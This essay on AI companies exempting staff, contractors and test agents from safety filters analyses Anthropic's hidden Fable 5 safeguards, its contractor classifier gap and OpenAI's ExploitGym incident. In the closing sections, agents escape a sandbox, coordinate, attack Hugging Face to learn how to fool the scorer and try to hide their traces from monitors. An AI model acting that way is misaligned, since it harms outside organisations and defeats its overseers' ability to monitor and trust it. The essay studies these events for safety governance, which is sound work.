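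Chan and colleagues propose safeguards of this kind, including robust monitoring of automated research, evaluation by independent parties, and isolated environments for certain tests and deployments, such as networks with no outside connection. They don't propose applying the same misuse filters to employees as to customers, and none of Nadella's seven principles requires it. Refusal training doesn't satisfy his demand for controls outside the model, since it changes the model itself. A blocking classifier is outside the model, but it is usually another model whose decisions are hard to explain, and he warns against surrounding one opaque model with others.

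The cyber filter is an exception, because it screens for the kind of attack code that a misbehaving agent might write. A company could reasonably leave this filter on for every agent that isn't doing security research.

Monitoring has serious weaknesses too. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide what they had done and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. According to Gioino, Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", and OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. A company that lowers its filters because it has good monitoring should first establish that the monitoring works on agents trying to avoid it. Containment is safer to rely on, because a missing network connection stops an agent even if no one understands its intentions.

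### How exemptions spread

Suppose a company gives a small team permission to use a model with one filter off. Opponents predict that the permission will cover many more people within a year or two, without anyone deciding to extend it.

Exemptions from safety filters may accumulate because researchers complain as soon as a request is blocked, but nobody notices a permission they no longer need. Managers therefore hear many reasons to grant exemptions and few reasons to withdraw them. If a company grants ten exemptions a month and each lasts three months, about 30 are in force at any time, but if none expires, there are 240 after two years. When each exempted account has a small chance of coming under hostile control, the chance that at least one does is roughly proportional to the number of accounts, so it is about eight times as high with 240 as with 30.

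Exemptions can also spread without any new approvals. If an engineer attaches an exemption to a platform instead of a person, everyone who later works on that platform gets it. This resembles the gap at Anthropic, where contractors worked under a setting meant for internal use. An employee's agents may inherit the employee's permissions. A colleague who needs a cooperative model for another project may copy an existing helpful-only model. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* tentatively suggests in a note that staff might reuse versions of a model that the company isn't tracking.

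The public evidence is little more than that hedged note and the contractor case, which shows that a setting can reach far more people than its designers intended. We can't tell how common this is, because the press doesn't report exemptions that stay within their limits.

Defenders of exemptions reply that companies should administer them better instead of banning them. A central list, automatic expiry and a named owner for each exemption would deal with most of the causes above. *AI Behind Closed Doors* itself discusses tiered access, which gives people different levels of access to internal systems, so its concerns don't imply that nobody should have an exemption. Defenders can add that a ban may also spread risk, because a team that can't get approval for an unfiltered model may keep an unofficial copy or use a freely downloadable model on a machine that nobody monitors.

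I find it hard to see a good answer to this reply if the company enforces the expiry dates. But renewals can become automatic, which leaves the dates with little effect. A company could check for this by counting how many exemptions are in force, how many were used in the past month, and how often reviewers refused a renewal. If reviewers never refuse one, the opponents' prediction is probably coming true.

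### What outsiders can check

A safety test measures a model with particular filters, tools and permissions, but staff inside the company may use the same model in a different setup. Results can differ greatly between setups, as Claude Opus 4.8's hacking scores with and without safeguards show. A reader who sees only the score with safeguards learns almost nothing about what an employee's agent can do.

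Chan made a similar point at the briefing, saying the summer's incidents suggested that the evaluations labs publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how the models had actually been used. He was guessing from a handful of cases, but outsiders have little else to go on. According to the Australian department's summary, 12 companies published safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but implementation can be mixed and the commitments are difficult to verify externally. Chan and colleagues add that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

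Keeping the filters on wouldn't solve this problem, because an outsider can't verify that a company left its filters on any more easily than that it limited its exemptions. Information about the setup that staff actually use does help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For a filter exemption, these could include the model's test results with the filter off, the number of people and agents using it that way, the safeguards still running, and who approved the exemption.

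Companies can fairly object to publishing all of this, because a list of exempted accounts would show attackers whose passwords to steal. They could give such details to auditors instead. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and third-party auditors on how they decide to widen the internal use of research systems, how they oversee those systems, and what incidents have occurred. An auditor with those records could compare the exemptions a company says it has granted with the ones its systems allow.

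## The case for one rule for insiders and outsiders

Some critics care less about how strict a company's filters are than about whether its own staff are exempt. They think a company shouldn't keep for its staff what it refuses to everyone else. It could follow this principle by restricting its staff as tightly as the public, or by giving the public, or at least outside researchers, the same access as its staff. Both ideas drew wide attention in June 2026, when Anthropic limited how customers could use a new model, Claude Fable 5, for AI research.

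### The Fable 5 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In the launch post, it described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The launch post didn't mention a fourth restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety information. The restriction covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest stage of training), setting up training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage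 on his blog the next day. In it, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the prompt, by applying steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it works, or by using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which here would train a small number of weights to make the model worse at one kind of task. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as expecting "minimal behavioral impact" on other requests.

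The same passage is the source of the 0.03% figure that people quoted on social media. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That average could hide a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations sent as many requests as the average customer, the share of their requests that got a weakened answer would be at least

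0.0003 / 0.001 = 30%.

They probably send more than the average customer, which would lower the share. But a team whose job is training models could still have run into the restriction every day.

Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon reversed part of the policy. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic explained, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let it ship the model quickly with few false positives.

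Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Opus now answers flagged requests in the company's apps, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, and the visible one may affect more people, since Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

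In a separate matter, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic suspended the model and later restored it.

### The objections and Anthropic's reasons

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected to the double standard itself. In a thread that Willison quotes, he proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work but give everyone else access. He thought Anthropic was doing the reverse by using the best model for its own research and hindering others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

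Howard added that he doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement and would rather "open it up and democratize it". His proposal is for companies that say they do want to slow it. He also claimed that under his rule the frontier by definition wouldn't advance, which is too strong. A rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to that rival instead. Progress would continue as companies overtook one another, but one company would find it harder to pull far ahead.

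Others objected to the effect on science. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "anti-science". He accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its cybersecurity and biology filters, and consistent in having them, but considered the AI-development filter damaging. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" supported the view that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that projects on cancer or Alzheimer's disease can include AI research. Anthropic says its classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect most AI research.

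The secrecy would have especially harmed outside testing. An evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 does AI research might have recorded a low score without knowing whether the model lacked the ability or a safeguard had limited it. When a filter is visible, the evaluator can at least count the blocked tasks and report a range of possible scores.

Safety researchers outside the company would have faced a similar problem. Suppose one of them asks Fable 5 to change a training pipeline so she can test whether the change makes the resulting model less deceptive. The weakened answer contains a subtle error, the experiment fails, and she abandons a method that works. Anthropic's own researchers could run the same experiment without that risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared for academic research for similar reasons.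 With the visible fallback, she knows which answers to distrust, but she still gets the weaker model.

Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that it worried about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems could pose similar risks without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier would also stop the people most willing to break those terms. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers, who had routinely got around Anthropic's ban on use in China, might now find it "nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with its latest model.

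Anthropic also has a legitimate commercial reason for the restriction, since no company has to help its rivals build a competing product. A heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". But a commercial reason doesn't make the restriction a safety measure. The safety concern is the overall pace of AI development, which Anthropic's own research also increases. Safety justifies the different treatment only if Anthropic would be more careful with faster progress than the customers it refuses.

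That is plausible for some of those customers. But the classifier is applied to the request, regardless of how careful the customer is, so a university group with good safeguards gets the same fallback as a reckless developer. In its launch post, Anthropic announced trusted access programmes to treat vetted customers differently in cybersecurity and biology, but none for AI research.

### Tying research to public release

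In November 2026, Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. He argues that the delay between internal use and release hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. He doesn't expect the rule to slow progress enough by itself, but he thinks it is clear, wouldn't cripple the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

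Brinton estimated the gap from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart plots Anthropic's public and internal models by date and capability index score. He compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average difference of about 5 points. Allowing for the period when Fable 5 was unavailable raised the average to 5.4. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by smaller teams.

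The index is AECI, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes as Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original so that it could compare models that had taken different tests. It assumes that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, will get roughly

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)),

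where a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. A point is therefore not a fixed number of extra tasks solved. Five points could be worth a large improvement on a benchmark that a model half solves, and almost nothing on one that it has nearly finished.

Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. That 20-point gain took about 14 months, so 5 points represents about three and a half months of progress at that pace. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and at that pace 5 points takes just under two months. These conversions are rough because Anthropic's version of the index may not match Epoch's scale exactly.

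Even a lead of two to four months affects what outsiders can see. Discussing the same chart in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. Including the internal models rules out that reading. This supports Brinton's complaint about transparency, since the public data alone left the speed-up open to doubt.

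The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes a variant in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to have been in public use for at least 90 days. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by saying that such models are far too dangerous to build their own successors. He thinks that making a model safe for the public is only part of what a company must do before trusting it to build a successor.

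His reply is convincing when the danger is the model's own misbehavior. If a company's monitors can't catch its model helping a customer with a bioweapon, the company has little reason to trust them to catch agents poisoning the next model's training data. But a model can also be unsafe to release because of what its users might ask for. A model that faithfully carries out any instruction could be disastrous if millions of strangers could use it, yet cause no trouble in a small team that never asks for a weapon. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore matters much more for a public release than for that team's use.

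Patel's rule also wouldn't give insiders and outsiders the same filters. He accepts that public models might refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them during the waiting period. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research as long as Fable was publicly available. Outsiders would then have the model but couldn't easily test the ability that most concerns him, which is speeding up AI research.

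### Concentration of power

Howard, Neyshabur and Patel all worry that private use of the best models will concentrate power. If a company's best model speeds up its research, the company builds the next model sooner. If only the company can use its best model, its lead can grow with each generation. Even a constant delay before release would leave the public further behind as progress sped up.

Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. Before a release, a company has to build classifiers and user interfaces, make arrangements with cloud partners, deal with legal questions, and train the model for everyday tasks such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from research. He also thinks companies may fear a public backlash if each release threatens more jobs, while research kept inside the company attracts less anger. And a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence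 first has less reason to care about sales of its current model.

The evidence for this argument about incentives is limited so far. Brinton's figure is an average for one company over seven months, so it doesn't establish whether the gap is widening. Mills's report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated reserving future models for internal use makes the prediction more credible. But companies still need sales to pay for computing power. Several also have models of similar strength, so a private lead at one wouldn't immediately leave all the others behind. This competition protects the other large AI companies better than it protects universities or governments.

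Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make them equally powerful. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's offhand remark that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public. A company that can run thousands of agents at once will get far more from a model than a researcher with one subscription.

### If staff get only what the public gets

A literal rule of equal restriction would apply Fable 5's AI-development filter to Anthropic's own engineers, who could no longer use the model to build pretraining pipelines. It would also rule out closed evaluations and red-teaming that require turning filters off. Brinton's version avoids the first problem because it restricts which models staff may use without requiring the same filters. It still has to allow some work on unreleased models, since a company can't test a model's safeguards without running it.

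That exception gives companies a reason to relabel research. Suppose a team asks an unreleased model to write 100,000 training examples and records the project as a test of the model's data quality. If the company later trains the successor on those examples, the unreleased model has helped build it. An auditor would struggle to judge the team's purpose, but could check which models produced the code and data used to build the successor. A rule about those inputs would be easier to enforce than a rule about what counts as research.

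The rule could also push companies to release models too soon. If staff can't do research with a model until it is public, every week spent improving the filters delays that research by a week. Companies already feel some of this pressure. Anthropic accepted overly broad biology safeguards so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it chose hidden safeguards for AI development partly because they were quicker to ship.

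A company could even comply by releasing a model in name only, with a very high price, tight limits on use and filters on every difficult subject. Regulators would need to define how many people must have access and how much the filters may block. Patel's 90 days would help because users could find problems before the model built anything, but they may not find many if few people have access.

Still, equal restriction has an advantage over the more familiar practice of keeping a model from the public until it passes safety tests. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. Under Brinton's rule, a failed test would hold up the company's own research too, so the company would have a strong reason to fix the problem. A government could also regulate internal use without tying it to release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation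 We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

### If the public gets what staff get

A company could also achieve full equality by removing the weapons filters for everyone. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons if it had no safeguards. If every customer had access without the filters, some hostile users would almost certainly get that help. Even Lambert, among the harshest critics of the AI-development filter, didn't ask for the weapons filters to be removed for everyone.

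The case for equal access is much stronger if it covers only AI development, because instructions for a training pipeline aren't a weapon. The harm Anthropic fears is indirect. If everyone could use the best model for AI research, developers with poor safeguards would also move faster. Howard can accept that because he wants self-improvement opened up, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

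A narrower option is to give vetted outside researchers the version that staff use, under a limited exemption with named users, a stated purpose and full logging. Evaluators could then measure what the model can really do, and safety researchers could rely on its answers. Some of the results would reach rivals through publication, as Anthropic's own published safety research already does.

Deciding who should vet the researchers is harder. If Anthropic chose them, it would be choosing the people who check its claims, and it would have a commercial reason to turn away anyone who might later build a competing model. An independent body could select the researchers instead and leave Anthropic only the security checks.

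## Whether the people inside can be trusted with unfiltered models

Supporters of lowering the filters say a company knows its own people. The best-documented test of that claim is a mistake at Anthropic. For eleven months, the company let about 50,000 people whom only outside vendors had vetted use its models without the biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic disclosed the mistake on 14 August 2026 in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment that its safety policy requires.

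### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic released its first models with these classifiers in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms. The people on those platforms produced about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,660 each. The vast majority could ask a model whatever they liked in open-ended conversations.

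The internal-use setting caused this by turning off both blocking and logging, so the system did not pass dangerous traffic to reviewers. The raw transcripts still existed, but someone would have had to search all of them to find a dangerous conversation.

Anthropic left the screening of these workers to the vendors. It later wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of the company's two chemical and biological threats, in which individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a known kind of weapon. Anthropic added in a footnote that before April 2026 someone with such plans could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

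In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published its first Risk Report. It listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The company now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic may well have vetted the customers who applied for exemptions as carefully as it claimed, but a large workforce on those platforms had the same freedom from the filters without having to apply.

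### What the later review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Where the transcript came from | Number | What staff then read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
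| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have been for either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is fairly strong evidence against sustained misuse. If Sonnet 5 caught 80% of dangerous conversations, it would miss a single one a fifth of the time. If there were five and its misses were independent, it would miss all five only about once in 3,000 cases. The misses could be less independent if someone used the same code words throughout.

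The review is less effective against someone who needs only one answer. Anthropic expects sustained help to be more dangerous than a single exchange, and the blogger thezvi agrees this is likely. But he points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, in which case a single exchange could matter a great deal.

The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger problem, because red-teamers ask for weapons advice as part of their job and a malicious one would look much like the others. Anthropic had itself named red-teaming as a route to misuse, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Even a reader who saw one might not have recognised it, because misuse depends on what the person meant to do with the answer.

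Many of the contractors probably didn't know that the classifiers were off, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how people would act if they knew they were exempt.

No published outside review covers this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the part on misbehaving models for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the text. Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal records and asked it to check the draft, but places that check in that same part of the report. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of Risk Reports since April 2026. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when that report was published.

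Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It wrote that the contractor gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, which would justify a higher rating even if every one of the 133 million exchanges was harmless. (It also raised its rating for misbehaving models by the same step, but because of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests.) Thezvi thinks undiscovered gaps are the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

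### How much the size of the group matters

A company has to decide whom to exempt from the filters before it can review what they do with the model, so it has to guess how likely anyone in the group is to misuse it.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 is both willing and able to use an unfiltered model for serious harm. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one. At this rate, the earlier formula for hijacked accounts gives about a 2% chance that a group of 2,000 employees includes at least one such person, and about a 39% chance for 50,000 contractors. The table also gives results for two other rates.

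| Share of people willing and able | Among 2,000 employees | Among 50,000 contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The two groups would carry about the same risk only if dangerous people were 25 times rarer among the contractors than among the employees. Careful screening might achieve something like that, but many of Anthropic's vendors couldn't have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker.

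The rate also depends on the model. A stronger model makes more people "able", because a weak one helps only those who already know most of what they need. A company that upgrades its model could therefore move down a row in the table, even with the same 2,000 employees and the same exemptions.

The calculation assumes that people took their jobs for ordinary reasons. If a group that wants a weapon seeks out lightly screened work that comes with an unfiltered model, the risk depends on whether the vendor would turn the group's applicant away, and hardly at all on how common such people are in the general population. On the other hand, a dangerous person who got the job would still have to discover that the filter was off, get correct answers, and do the laboratory work before they could carry out an attack.

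There is one documented case of contractors deliberately going beyond what Anthropic allowed. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without classifiers to block biological content. This access remained available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or reached customer data.

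If three of roughly 50,000 people took part, that would be six in 100,000, counting only those someone reported. This figure can't replace the rate in the calculation, because wanting to use a better model is very different from wanting to kill people. Thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors were after biological weapons, and would worry most that they were collecting answers to train a rival model. But the incident shows that some contractors will break rules to get access to a model, and that Anthropic's monitoring didn't catch them first.

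### Why logging matters as much as blocking

After the API-key incident, Anthropic could check what the contractors had done because it had logs. For the larger gap, it had to run a model over eleven months of messages, which was possible only because companies keep human-feedback conversations to train on. Nobody could have done that review on a system that deletes conversations after a few days.

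Logs would probably also have exposed the gap much earlier. Red-teamers were using these platforms to ask about biological weapons, so a working classifier should have flagged conversations regularly. A count of flags for each platform would have stayed at zero for months, making it obvious that something was broken. Reading the flagged conversations wouldn't have been much work either. Sonnet 5's 1,197 transcripts amount to fewer than four a day, though a live classifier might have raised more false alarms.

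Blocking and logging protect people best when they can't fail together. Suppose a blocking classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and reviewers reading the logs miss 20%. If the two fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests escape both. If a single setting turns off both, all of them do. A company that wants to let a researcher past the classifier should therefore control logging through a separate setting, preferably managed by a different team.

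Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 also included threat intelligence and a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and both need a record of what people asked. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) illustrates how investigators use such records. They label each group they observe abusing Claude and try to estimate how much more harm the group did with AI than it would have done without.

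Fear of dismissal, which supporters of exemptions count as a protection, deters misuse only if someone could discover it. A log of every successful request for weapons advice would be worth stealing, which is a reason to limit who can read the logs, but not a good reason to stop keeping them.

### The 2025 change on insiders and model theft

Someone who can copy a model's weights doesn't need an exemption from the safety filters, because they can run the copy elsewhere and train away its refusals. So a company deciding whom to trust with unfiltered models also has to consider which employees could steal one.

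In May 2025, the same month that the contractor gap began, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the stricter of the two levels of protection it then used. The standard had required security to withstand theft by employees even if they had some access to "systems that process model weights". A revision dated 14 May, listed in the version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer required protection against those employees, whom Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4.

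Anthropic described the change as minor. It argued that stolen models account for little of the danger that amateurs will build weapons, and that the other capability that triggered ASL-3, doing the work of an entry-level researcher, poses risks that don't depend on theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the change was small. Anthropic hadn't explained which systems it meant or what fraction of its employees could access them. He thought a natural reading of the exclusion could cover anyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. He also questioned whether a company could be well protected from organised criminals without meeting the old standard, because criminals typically break in by taking over an insider's account.

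Greenblatt also objected that if the security standard no longer covers theft by employees, they will find it harder to tell whether the company is meeting it. Employees can judge a company's security by asking themselves how easily they could steal the model, but that test wouldn't apply to a standard that excludes them. They would also have weaker grounds for complaint when security is poor.

He also disagreed with Anthropic's reasons. Thieves might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who want weapons. A model that can do a junior researcher's work could also help whoever stole it develop AI faster, including developers with worse safeguards. And ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, which he considered very high.

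The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard, though he listed innocent explanations, such as that the company might have had temporary measures that met the standard but cost too much to keep up. He was somewhat sympathetic to the argument about amateurs and weapons, and didn't think the lower security mattered much for Opus 4 itself. He also said that other companies had made weaker commitments. One commenter replied that a company may reasonably lower a standard late if it understands the risk better by then. Greenblatt accepted that this can happen, but wanted such a company to explain why it waited until the standard was about to apply.

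His objection about numbers is hard to answer without a figure from Anthropic. Excluding 20 engineers who maintain the servers would be a minor change, but excluding 1,000 researchers would remove much of the protection against insiders. By August 2026, according to thezvi, the company was recommending that the whole industry keep theft from significantly raising the risk of catastrophe, "even if malicious insiders have high levels of access". He notes that Anthropic's security for its own model weights was still at ASL-3.

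The change affects how much an exemption matters, because a classifier does little to restrict an employee who could already copy the weights. The change is not evidence that any employee has tried to steal a model.

### What this says about employees

Nearly all the evidence about misuse by insiders concerns contractors. Many of their vendors screened them poorly, and a few contractors broke the rules to reach other models. A review found no sign that any contractor sought a weapon, but it had some blind spots. Employees are a smaller group, and the company hires them directly. There is no publicly known case of an Anthropic employee using an unfiltered model to plan serious harm, but little checking that could have found one has been published.

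Anthropic's routine monitoring of internal use might not catch an employee misusing an unfiltered model. According to thezvi, it mainly targets models that deceive their users, sabotage their tasks or weaken security, and it excludes steps in which the model uses no tools. It would probably miss an employee who typed a question about a pathogen and read the answer. On 31 August Anthropic extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced models as agents, but this too mostly protects against misbehaviour by the agents. In the longer term, the company aims to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for concerning behaviour by people as well as models.

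The August report does describe one failure that began with an employee, whose AI use nobody was monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that were also unmonitored. The employee was careless, and screening for malice wouldn't have prevented the failure.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, although Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. Better evidence about employees wouldn't take much work to gather. Someone outside the Anthropic teams that produced the 757 transcripts could start by reading a random sample of them, as staff did with the red-teamers' transcripts.

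## Whether the models can be trusted without filters

Screening employees doesn't help when the model itself causes the harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in which the companies had switched off some safeguards. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. Alan Chan of GovAI has suggested that missing cyber safeguards contributed to some of the incidents. Supporters of lower filters can answer that the real problem was badly sealed test environments.

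Each incident could have up to three causes. The misuse filters were off, so nothing blocked the model from writing attack code. Monitoring may have been missing, or people may not have acted on what it showed. The sandbox may also have been faulty. One way to separate these causes is to ask whether each safeguard would have prevented the harm, and whether the company could have used it without ruining the test.

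### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent is given a weakness in a piece of software and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI tested a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Both ran in a sandbox that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Most of the trouble came from the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

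OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July and wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", because the test measured hacking ability. OpenAI specified in its August technical report that it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. It had also left out two protections against misbehaving models: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run.

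The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

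Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents still tried to get passing scores, and within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. They expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not check this.

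OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. At least one refused. METR's paraphrase of that agent's reasoning, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, describes the plan as "malicious activity".

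OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that agents had internet access they shouldn't have had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using a message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline and rebuilt it. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

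OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems prompted the company to investigate. Staff connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had mainly used it on internal coding agents and not on research tests.

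OpenAI says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. That is very likely, but ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, so the classifiers would have flagged the assigned work too and prevented the harm by ending the test.

The case for leaving off the other two protections is weaker. In preliminary experiments, models attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often with the instructions and software that customers get as with research prompts. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. It would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent can pass a stolen password to all the others.

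The benefit of better monitoring is harder to estimate. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company made that estimate already knowing what to look for, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Nobody stopped the test on 27 June. A secure sandbox would have prevented the attack without anyone having to decide to stop the test.

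METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the investigation period to end on 13 July, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says it has noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and they handed much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Commenters on LessWrong objected that the investigators had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

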